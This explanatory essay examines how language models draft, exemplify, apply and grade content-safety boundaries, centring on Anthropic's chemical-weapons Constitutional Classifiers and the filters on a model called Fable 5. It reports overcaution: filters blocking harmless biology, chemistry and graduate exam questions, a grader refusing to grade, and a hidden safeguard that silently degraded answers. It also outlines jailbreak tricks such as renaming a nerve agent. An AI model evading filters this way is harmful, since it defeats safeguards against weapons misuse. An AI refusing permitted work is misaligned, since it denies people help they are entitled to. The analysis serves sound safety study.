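# Letting a language model draw the boundaries of forbidden categories

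## How a written policy becomes a boundary

A safety policy is a written statement of what content an AI service, online platform or training dataset may and may not contain. These policies tend to be short, and someone has to work out whether each actual case is allowed. Companies increasingly give that work to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. The model may expand a sentence of policy into detailed rules, compile word lists, write examples, or label content item by item. This work helps set the *boundary*, the line that separates forbidden cases from allowed ones in practice, whether or not anyone has written it down.

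Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for the company's Claude models. The filters are based on a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Those two cases are easy, but many questions about mustard gas don't ask for a recipe. A student wants to know how the gas injures the lungs, a nurse asks how to clean it off skin, a novelist needs a convincing factory scene, and a chemist has a question about an industrial compound that is also used in weapons. The policy's line about mustard doesn't settle any of these. Some of them are *borderline cases*, on which competent readers of the same policy can reasonably differ.

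### A clear core and an uncertain edge

Legal philosophers worked on this problem long before content filters existed, and their standard example is a ban on vehicles in a park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) pointed out that the ban plainly covers a car, then asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Logic can show what follows if a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but not whether it counts, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

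A longer and more exact rule leaves fewer uncertain cases but cannot eliminate them. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rules about how to interpret a rule also consist of general words, which themselves need interpreting. Drafters also cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they often have no settled aim about a new case until it turns up. For example, a council that bans cars because it values quiet over drivers' convenience has not yet decided whether quiet also matters more than letting children ride an electric toy car.

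The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the ban would keep out a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train, and the other has brought a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as worded, but its purpose is to stop people like the man with the blanket.

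Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the example of a passenger who falls asleep in a station where sleeping is banned to that of a truck on a pedestal in a park where vehicles are banned. One can argue that the truck is no longer a vehicle, but nobody can deny that the passenger slept. The difference matters for content policies because better wording can fix an unclear rule but not a clear one that gives a bad result. Schauer also describes rules that are vague throughout, such as a speed limit that requires only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving. A policy against "harmful" content is closer to that speed limit than to the ban on vehicles.

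David Turner turned the park rule into an online game to illustrate the difficulty of content moderation. Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* reports 9,432 different sets of answers from 36,902 players. Only 11.7 per cent of players shared the most popular set, even though most of them came from a single technology forum and were probably more alike than the general public. This figure overstates disagreement about any single case, because players had to match on every question. If nine people in ten gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, independently, only about 12 per cent would give it to all twenty. But a boundary consists of all its cases, so two careful readers who agree on nearly all of them can easily draw different boundaries.

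### Synonyms, neighbours and exceptions

A *drafter*, the model or person that expands a short policy into detail, has to list three kinds of thing.

Synonyms are other names for what the rule plainly covers, such as "automobile", "car" and "lorry". A list of them may omit slang, misspellings, foreign words or new code words. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters, one of the more successful tricks was to replace the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word such as "water". The list may also block harmless text, because many words have innocent senses. For example, a filter that looks for "mustard" to catch mentions of mustard gas will also block text about the condiment.

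A dictionary can't settle whether borderline cases such as the bicycle and the skateboard count as vehicles. They share some features with a car and lack others, so the drafter has to choose based on the rule's purpose, or guess at the purpose if nobody has stated it. Hart described a bad way of choosing, which is to pick a few features of the standard case and treat them as a complete test. If a vehicle is whatever normally travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself, then the ban covers a child's electric car but not a bicycle. This test is easy to apply but has little to do with keeping the park peaceful. It settles future cases, in Hart's later phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark". A model that has to supply crisp criteria for a loose policy can easily produce such a test.

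An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so letting it past a ban on vehicles takes an exception rather than a clearer definition. *The Exception Proves the Rule* (Holton, 2010) discusses Hart's example of a promise to visit a friend, which is clear but may be broken to help somebody who is dangerously ill. Hart believed that nobody could list all such exceptions, and that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. On Holton's account, a moral rule holds in a given case as long as no other true rule covers the same facts, adds a further relevant one and reaches the opposite verdict. For example, "killing is wrong" gives way to "killing in self-defence is not wrong". A drafter therefore cannot find the exceptions by studying the original rule more closely, because they come from everything else that people care about. If the drafter forgets the exception for ambulances, the ban keeps them out, and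 if the drafter words it loosely, as "emergency use", the ban lets in every driver who claims an emergency.

People disagree about whether whoever applies a rule should be free to add exceptions to it. One commenter on Turner's game found it obvious that ambulances need not obey the sign. Schauer is more cautious, because keeping judges and police officers from rewriting rules as they think best may mean accepting an occasional bad result. Designers of content filters face the same choice. A model that is free to infer exceptions can help the nurse who asks about mustard gas on skin, but it can also help an attacker who pretends to be a nurse.

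There is good evidence that models can interpret a rule by its purpose as well as its wording. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people and several models a set of rules, including the park rule and a ban on dogs in a restaurant. In some cases, a rule's wording and purpose supported different answers. A blind man's guide dog breaks the wording of the restaurant's rule but disturbs no one, while a badly behaved pet monkey disturbs people but isn't a dog. Both wording and purpose affected the judgments of models and people. In a follow-up with newer models, the median correlation between average model ratings and average human ratings was about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the models' answers varied less than the people's, so a thousand answers from one model cannot substitute for the answers of a thousand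 people. Anyone who consults only the model may think a case is settled when the public is divided on it.

### Four jobs

Discussions of AI rule-following often fail to separate jobs that different people or systems could do. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) divide one common way of training models on written principles into rule creation, rule application and enforcement, by analogy with legislatures, courts and those who carry out their decisions. They argue that ambiguity enters both when people write the rules and when a model applies them, and that AI training has no counterpart to the appeal courts that keep legal interpretation in check. A slightly different division is more useful for content policies.

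| Job | In the park | When a language model does it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the rules | The council spells out what counts as a vehicle | The model expands a short policy into definitions, terms and exceptions |
| Writing examples | A trainer prepares sample cases for new attendants | The model writes synthetic data: invented requests and answers on both sides of the line |
| Applying the rules | An attendant stops people at the gate | The model labels each piece of content as forbidden or allowed |
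| Validating the result | An inspector compares the attendant's decisions with what the council wanted | The model grades a sample of decisions |

A model can apply rules in two ways. A *reader model* receives the policy together with the content it judges, so changing the policy's text can move the boundary immediately. A *classifier* learns from labelled examples and may never receive the policy. Its boundary depends on those examples, including whatever their writer misunderstood or left out. In Anthropic's system, Claude helps write the examples, and separate classifiers apply the boundary. During the public test, a Claude model also graded whether attackers had extracted enough detail to count as harmful.

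Giving several jobs to one model helps because the drafter and the reader will probably interpret the words the same way, but they will also make the same mistakes. Suppose the drafter omits skateboards. The examples then contain no skateboards, the classifier learns nothing about them, and a validator with the same gap does not test for them. Two independent checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss about one in a hundred, but if the second is a copy of the first, the pair may still miss one in ten.

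### Four questions to ask of a boundary

*Consistency* is the easiest property to measure, but it has several meanings. It can mean that a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated, that its answer survives a change in wording, that other models interpret the policy the same way, or that a later version of the model agrees with an earlier one. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. For example, a model whose settings remove all randomness will repeat its answer to an identical question but may change it after a trivial rewording. Researchers usually express consistency between different readers as an agreement statistic.

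*Auditability* is how well an outsider can find out where a boundary lies, why, and who put it there. A judge who rules on the bicycle normally gives reasons, and somebody can appeal. A classifier's boundary depends on millions of numerical settings, and publishing the policy does not reveal it. Outsiders can learn more if the operator also releases the detailed rules and the examples, or lets them submit test cases.

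*Manipulability* concerns what can move the boundary when neither the policy nor the substance of the case has changed. Nunes and colleagues came across a small example when they told models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen, although the instruction had no effect on actual processing time. When a case broke only the wording of a rule, Gemini Pro 1.5 found a violation 54 per cent of the time under the four-second instruction and 70 per cent under the fifteen-second one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were unaffected, but all four of the newer, smaller models in a later experiment were affected to some extent. An attacker would look for stronger methods, such as disguising the content or falsely claiming an exception.

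*Validity* is whether the line lies where it ought to. That calls for a standard from outside the model, and the quarrel between Hart and Fuller is a warning that people may disagree about the standard too. For the park, one can ask the council what it was trying to protect. For mustard gas, a chemist's judgement of what would help a poisoner is worth more than a show of hands. Consistency is no substitute, as a filter that blocks every text containing the word "mustard" makes plain:

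> Recipe for mustard gas: forbidden, 1,000 times out of 1,000.
> Recipe for mustard: forbidden, 1,000 times out of 1,000.

### Counting the errors

A filter can mistakenly block allowed content, like the mustard recipe (a *false positive*), or let forbidden content through (a *false negative*). Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests really are forbidden and the filter blocks 60.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
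|---|---|---|
| Forbidden (50) | 40 | 10 false negatives |
| Allowed (950) | 20 false positives | 930 |

*Precision* is the share of blocked requests that deserved it: 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. *Recall* is the share of forbidden requests that the filter caught: 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. A filter can buy either one at the expense of the other. If it blocks everything, its recall is perfect and its precision is 5 per cent. The *F1 score* combines them in a way that punishes a low value of either:

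F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. The filter classifies 970 of the 1,000 requests correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify 950 correctly and miss every forbidden request.

F1 has its own weaknesses. It gives precision and recall equal weight, although refusing someone a recipe does much less harm than helping someone carry out a chemical attack. It also depends on how common forbidden content is. If only one request in 1,000 were forbidden and the filter kept the same error rates, it would block an average of about 21 harmless requests and 0.8 forbidden ones per 1,000, and precision would fall from 67 per cent to about 4 per cent. Counting errors also requires correct labels. If the model that drew the boundary supplies them, a perfect F1 score shows only that the model's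 judgments are consistent.

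## Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution and the classifiers trained on it

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps. One classifier reads what the user writes, another reads the model's answer as it appears, and either can block the exchange.

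Anthropic described two versions of the classifiers in January 2025. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. It held up well but refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. A later version covered only chemical weapons and refused far less. Anthropic published the later version's constitution, and most of the evidence about where the boundary fell also comes from that version.

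### The published constitution

The constitution fits on two pages. The half that lists harmful content forbids "any conversation about any Schedule-1 chemical" that deals with acquiring the chemical, producing it, putting it into a usable form, or weaponizing and delivering it. It also forbids help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks for any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical. Two other entries cover data on how to access chemical laboratories and on when and where chemical research is happening.

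The schedules are part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 is mainly for substances that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals also pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk.

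Referring to the treaty saves the drafter much work and handles synonyms and closely related chemicals more cleanly than any list of words could. Many entries carry a registry number, which identifies a substance whatever people call it. Others describe a family of chemicals by structure, which covers related substances without listing each one, as a guide from the OPCW explains. Two chemists who check whether a substance belongs to Schedule 1 should reach the same answer.

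But negotiators wrote the schedules to tell inspectors which chemicals to verify, and according to the annex, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A substance that armies have used and factories also make in bulk would normally fall under Schedule 3, which Anthropic's constitution doesn't mention. The schedules also cover only which substances count, not how much anyone may say about them.

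The harmless half of the constitution is much longer and has three groups of entries:

- *Harmless chemistry* has about forty entries, among them cooking, soap, batteries, fireworks and school laboratory procedures.
- *Harmful non-chemistry* includes building a bomb, hacking into a hospital and insider trading. These entries count as harmless here because this filter's only job is to catch chemical weapons.
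- *Harmless non-chemistry* ranges from string theory to making a sandwich.

Some of the harmless entries look odd on their own, such as "purification of natural gas", "increasing concentration when working" and "developing release systems for a computer program". Each uses a word or idea from the harmful list in an innocent sense, presumably to stop the classifier from treating the words themselves as harmful.

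Other entries are very loose. One permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", but "basic" has no precise meaning, and what is basic to a chemist may be new to everyone else. The harmful and harmless lists can also overlap. "Accessing a college laboratory" counts as harmless and data on how to access chemical laboratories counts as harmful, so a question about getting into a college chemistry laboratory fits both entries, and the constitution has no rule for which takes precedence.

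The student's question about lung injuries from mustard gas and the nurse's question about cleaning skin are not about topics the constitution forbids. The novelist's factory scene involves producing a Schedule 1 chemical, which the constitution forbids discussing, but a vague enough scene also counts as "vague information", which it allows. The chemist's case depends almost entirely on the compound's schedule, because the constitution restricts talk about making a Schedule 1 compound but restricts only help with evading controls for a Schedule 2 compound.

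### Who decides at each step

Anthropic chose the classes. After that, models made most of the decisions about individual cases.

A *helpful-only* model, which Anthropic has trained to assist users but not to refuse dangerous requests, writes queries for every class and then harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary Claude model would refuse much of this work. The classifier learns what "very basic or vague" means only from these examples, so the helpful-only model in effect defines the phrase. If the examples of basic information include only the names of nerve agents, the classifier may block a question about the symptoms they cause. Each example is labeled by the class it was written to illustrate, so an overly detailed answer written as basic information is still labeled harmless, which trains the classifier to allow that detail.

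Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, so another model removes refusals that could otherwise enter the training data as examples of harmful answers. Which examples are kept therefore depends on what this model classifies as a refusal.

Models then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. The new versions keep the original labels, on the assumption that the meaning hasn't changed. But a paraphrase can easily make a precise request vague, and under this constitution that can change whether the request is forbidden. Anthropic checked for such changes in the prompts it used for automated testing by comparing an unguarded model's answers to the original and altered questions. It dropped the altered question if the answers had too little in common.

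The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains on the finished examples and on harmless queries from outside contractors. With each conversation, the input classifier also receives a standing instruction that words the boundary differently. Under this instruction, the classifier judges whether anything in the conversation "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons", a test based on consequences, with no reference to the treaty. The classifier should be cautious with suspicious text but not "too overzealous", and should use its "best judgment" to balance the two.

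The instruction also adds a prohibition that is not in the published constitution. The classifier must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message says. This would include a fantasy writer teaching Claude an invented elvish language. Anthropic knowingly accepted that the rule would catch harmless cases like this, the same trade-off Schauer describes in his defence of rules that officials may not rewrite.

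Finally, the classifiers give scores, and somebody has to choose the score at which they block. People at Anthropic decided how many mistaken refusals they would tolerate, but not which ones, and looked for the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the whole system could refuse at most 0.5 per cent more than an unguarded model. For single questions from the same collection, the limit was 5 per cent.

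### How harmless examples help catch attacks

Anthropic tested whether the harmless half of the constitution mattered by training classifiers without the examples written from it, while keeping the contractors' harmless queries. Including the examples made the system over 40 per cent more robust to attack.

Examples about soap and sandwiches help to catch people asking about nerve agents, probably because they let Anthropic set a lower cut-off for refusing messages. Suppose a poorly trained classifier scores messages from 0 to 100 and gives innocent questions about fireworks an 80. To avoid refusing them, Anthropic has to set the cut-off above 80, so a disguised attack that scores 70 gets through. If better examples bring the fireworks questions down to 40, Anthropic can lower the cut-off to 50 and block the attack. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic gives the same explanation in general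 terms.

Leaving out any one of the three harmless groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads answers. Guidance on unrelated subjects, such as forged identity cards, evidently helps a chemical-weapons filter. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

In early experiments, Anthropic looked for topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless half of the list and retrained, which reduced false positives. Repeating this process could keep improving the list, but it only corrects mistakes that somebody notices, so users whose complaints never reach the company can't influence the list this way.

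### Mistakes by field

The overall rate of mistaken refusals was low, but it varied enormously with the subject.

| Material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 general conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% more refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, besides the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of examination questions | 1.50% blocked |
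| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% blocked |

The increase on general traffic was about 19 conversations in 5,000, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The figure for chemistry conversations was about nine times as high, and the system blocked more than one in four graduate-level questions. A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still serve chemists very badly. If one conversation in a hundred were about graduate chemistry and the filter blocked 26 per cent of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be only 0.26 per cent.

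The 3.4 per cent figure depends on Anthropic's assumption that every conversation in the sample was benign. A Claude model selected the conversations because they were about chemistry, without being instructed to check whether they were safe. Most surely were, but if a few did ask for help with a weapon, blocking them was correct. This doubt hardly applies to the examination questions.

Anthropic blames the poor GPQA result on the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on such questions at the same level of robustness. Another possible explanation is that the constitution's harmless chemistry consists mostly of everyday life and school lessons, so the model that wrote the training examples had little reason to produce harmless advanced chemistry. The success of adding over-refused topics to the list supports this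 explanation. Both explanations may be right, but the first calls for a larger classifier and the second for a longer list.

### The effect of the starting model

A classifier like this starts as an existing language model. Anthropic tested whether the choice of model mattered by giving the same training to three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the *base model*, which had only been trained to predict text; a version with the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless; and a helpful-only version.

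The base model made the best classifier. Anthropic attributes this to safety training, which it says leaves a model with a notion of harm that conflicts with the constitution's. Such a model may, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, although the constitution covers only those involving chemical weapons. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The helpful-only version also did worse than the base model, so a habit of refusing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps any earlier training in how to answer people interferes.

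Whatever the cause, two companies could use the same constitution and examples and still end up with different boundaries because they started from different models.

### Keeping examples away from the line

Anthropic advises other developers to check that harmless training queries "do not approach the classification boundary". It learned this from its own automated attacks, which a model invented for use as training data. Anthropic could balance these attacks with harmless questions on the same dangerous subjects, such as what sarin is, how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons and whether international law bans them. It left this material out when it trained the chemical-weapons classifiers, because the benign examples were so similar to the forbidden classes that they made the data noisy, with opposite labels on nearly identical questions.

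This is reasonable engineering advice, although Anthropic says it did not test all its tips in controlled experiments. But it leaves the training data consisting mainly of clear cases on either side, with little in between. The classifier still has to score the nurse's question about mustard gas on skin, and with no similar example in the data, the score depends on whether the question happens to look more like laboratory safety or handling a weapon. Neither a person nor the model that wrote the examples chose that result. Hart complained that rigid definitions settle future cases before anyone knows what those cases involve, but people can at least read a definition and object to it.

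*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes openly available filters from Astroware AI that borrow Anthropic's method but take the opposite approach to borderline cases. For every harmful subcategory, a model writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic in similar words, so that only the intent differs. For example, arsonists and fire investigators both talk about accelerants and pour patterns. The training and test data together contain 1,259,451 records, of which 47.9 per cent are harmless requests close to a forbidden subject. On seven public safety tests, the smaller filter wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 per cent of harmful ones.

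These results don't refute Anthropic's advice, since the tests cover safety in general and the two systems differ in many other ways. The approaches may also be compatible. Examples close to the boundary confuse a classifier if their labels are unreliable, and HaloGuard's designers try to make the labels reliable by telling the model what separates the twins. But a filter can judge intent only from the text, and anyone can claim to be a fire investigator. Perhaps for that reason, HaloGuard's constitution counts little as harmless around its most dangerous subjects, which include chemical weapons.

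Another option is to settle more borderline cases in writing. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate constitution for each category of harm. The harassment constitution alone is more than 300 lines long, and each rule is there to settle a borderline case. A model reads the whole document every time it labels a conversation. Whoever writes the examples therefore has much less to decide on their own, and an outsider can dispute a specific rule.

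### From research to deployment

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with three categories of use: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but relate to the threats in question. A model wrote examples for all three. The third category covers borderline cases, but the filter still has to either block a message or let it pass.

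Specialists from Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere advised on how someone might try to build a weapon and where they would get stuck. Anthropic kept the details secret to avoid encouraging anyone, and the report does not reproduce the constitution. Outsiders can therefore inspect less of the deployed system than of the research version.

Anthropic admitted that its protections often blocked single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although it did not intend them to. In this case the policy was clear and the company knew what it meant, but the actual boundary was in a different place.

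Anthropic also handles exceptions outside the classifier. Organisations with legitimate scientific needs can apply for exemptions from some blocking. They must already have a relationship with the company and pass checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. This process is much harder to abuse than an exception for anyone who claims to be a scientist, but it suits a laboratory better than a novelist working alone.

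The next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. A first check, which takes very little compute, uses the patterns of activity inside Claude as it writes and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more thorough classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a *shadow deployment*, a trial on real traffic alongside the live service, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

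Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post announcing the system, calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original 0.38 per cent. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different constitutions and different ways of counting. An updated build of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent when Anthropic measured it on production traffic, which makes the improvement about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, but cost more to run.

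The new figure also covers every flagged query, including any that deserved it, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by subject, so we can't tell whether graduate chemists still have one question in four blocked. There is some cause for concern, because the first check, which uses little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often when used alone than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic suggests that future work could include writing targeted examples to teach classifiers the intended boundary. Somebody would first have to decide what that boundary is, and the change would reverse Anthropic's earlier practice of keeping harmless examples at a distance.

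### What the outside testers measured

For the prototype, Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get Claude to answer all of them. About 183 of the 405 people it invited took an active part, and none got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In a public trial of a later system in February 2025, 339 participants produced one universal jailbreak. Testers could sometimes get past the first system by renaming things. Testers attacked the 2026 system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

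Models also determined what counted as a harmful answer. For each forbidden question, a helpful-only model wrote five answers, and another model turned their main points into a *rubric*, a list of the topics a full answer would cover. A grading model then counted how many of those topics appeared in the answer a tester extracted.

The threshold for counting an answer as harmful differed between tests. In the contest for the prototype, an answer had to cover at least half as many of the rubric's topics as a typical unguarded answer. In the later automated tests, a quarter was enough, as long as another model agreed that the answer addressed the question. If a typical unguarded answer covered eight topics, the threshold would be four in the contest and two in the automated tests.

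Both pass marks measure how closely an answer resembles what an unguarded Claude would have written, not whether it would help a poisoner. If Claude gets the chemistry wrong, the rubric contains the same error. Anthropic's staff read some of the high-scoring answers and judged them less useful than their scores implied, and the company concluded that rubrics sometimes fail to separate general knowledge from practical instructions. Anthropic still used model-written rubrics for the 2026 system and added models to screen out refusals.

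The grader's own training could also interfere with grading. In the public trial, Anthropic found that Claude had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent for one question, but rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 per cent of submissions. Claude 3 Opus also helped choose the testers for the prototype by scoring most applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores.

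All this testing measured resistance to attack, starting from questions that Anthropic had already classed as forbidden. The testers had no reason to report that the filter had blocked a chemistry examination, or to argue that a novelist should be allowed a factory scene. A filter that refused every message would have defeated them all, and the prototype refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. To learn whether it had drawn the boundary correctly, Anthropic would have needed toxicologists, nurses and working chemists to label borderline questions without seeing the classifiers' decisions. Neither of its two papers reports such labelling.

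## Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters

Most of the known errors of Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter were unintended, but with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, the company deliberately blocked a great many requests it believed were harmless. It then moved the boundary twice in two months, first to block more cybersecurity work and then to allow more biology.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations. The public version has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, when a classifier fires in the company's own apps, a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead and the user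 sees a notice about the switch. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a stated category, unless its developer has arranged a substitute.

### Why the launch filter covered nearly all biology

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become much better at practical science. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. The model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

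The system card has similar evidence from chemistry. Chemists who tested the model by posing as attackers came up with plans that looked plausible on paper and relied partly on chemicals outside the treaty schedules, although the model could not overcome some practical obstacles. Anthropic's earlier constitution tied its main prohibitions to those schedules, so a filter that followed it literally would have missed such chemicals.

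Anthropic blocked harmless questions, such as those about natural selection, because a crude filter let it release the model to everyone else straight away, while a precise one would have taken longer to build. It later estimated that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure combines justified and unjustified diversions and, like the averages for the earlier filter, does not show the effect on specialists separately.

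### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning with a diagram of cybersecurity requests. Clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, are at one end. Ambiguous requests, such as finding security weaknesses, come next because they could serve either defence or attack. The classifiers are meant to block both. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, a range Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

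The margin protects against two kinds of failure. If the classifier slightly underestimates how dangerous a request is, the request may still be blocked. If an attacker finds a trick that gets a little past the boundary, it may unlock only harmless material.

Requests in the margin can be clearly safe. Biologists would agree that a question about giraffes' necks is safe, and Anthropic was nearly sure of this too, but it blocked such questions because they were close to dangerous ones.

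How wide the margin should be depends on values as well as engineering. If one request in 10,000 within the margin came from somebody dangerous, blocking a million requests there would stop 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 harmless ones. That would be absurd for a spam filter but might be reasonable for a filter against engineered pandemics, especially if the harmless users still get a decent answer from a weaker model. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has published no such estimate for its own margin.

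The margin also makes "false positive" ambiguous. Diverting a harmless question about giraffes is a false positive if the standard is harm, but correct if the standard is the boundary Anthropic chose for the launch. Better training can fix a classifier that misreads its instructions, but instructions that are too broad have to be changed.

### Complaints and a small outside test

Security researchers objected within days. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that the filter classified a request for secure code as cybersecurity work instead of good engineering, and sent the user to the weaker model. He thought the filter was "keyword based". Another researcher had trouble with a simple code review. But the article also quotes a member of a security start-up who preferred filters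 that catch too much at launch and loosen over time.

According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the first message in nearly all his sessions, even if he had typed only "Hello". This may be because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

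The best outside measurement from the first weeks is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published without an author's name on a site called "seconds0". The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the set of exam questions Anthropic had used on its earlier filter, and gave all 120 to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with the same short instruction. Opus 4.8 answered every question, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36 per cent.

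| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions asked what happens to a giraffe population when a change in the environment favours the tallest animals. Another asked how long the body takes to fully rebuild its phosphocreatine after very hard exercise. Because Opus 4.8 answered the same questions through the same software, the test is good evidence that Fable 5's filter caused the blocks. It also shows that the filter blocked ordinary coursework in biology, chemistry and medicine rather than in every subject.

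The evidence for the tester's most striking finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, is much weaker. If the filter blocked both subjects at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The overall figure of 36 per cent depends on which subjects the tester chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real users encountered the filter. The tester also warned that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time without changing the model.

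Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. By that standard, the filter handled all 15 school questions correctly, and its only errors in biology were the four virology questions it let through. The tester instead counted every block as a mistake, assuming the filter targeted advanced research.

The computer security results count against Suiche's keyword theory, since exam questions on that subject are full of the vocabulary he had in mind. But they don't show that the cybersecurity filter was accurate. A filter that blocked one such question in ten would still let 15 in a row through about a fifth of the time. Suiche was also asking for code, and the filter may treat a request to write software differently from a multiple-choice question.

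### A safeguard that users could not see

The anonymous tester could count blocks because each one produced an error message. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with another safeguard, for which this method would not have worked. It applied to work on building frontier language models, such as setting up training systems or designing specialised chips.

According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods, which included rewriting the user's prompt and using *steering vectors*, which adjust the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction.

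A user could not tell whether the safeguard had fired, so they could not appeal against it or know whether a poor answer was the best Fable 5 could do. An outside tester would have had to show that answers on one narrow subject were worse than they should have been, without access to the unrestricted model for comparison. Mistakes would also have done more damage, because a researcher who received secretly weakened code might have built on it. When the filter wrongly diverts a researcher to Opus 4.8, they know to check the answer or try another tool.

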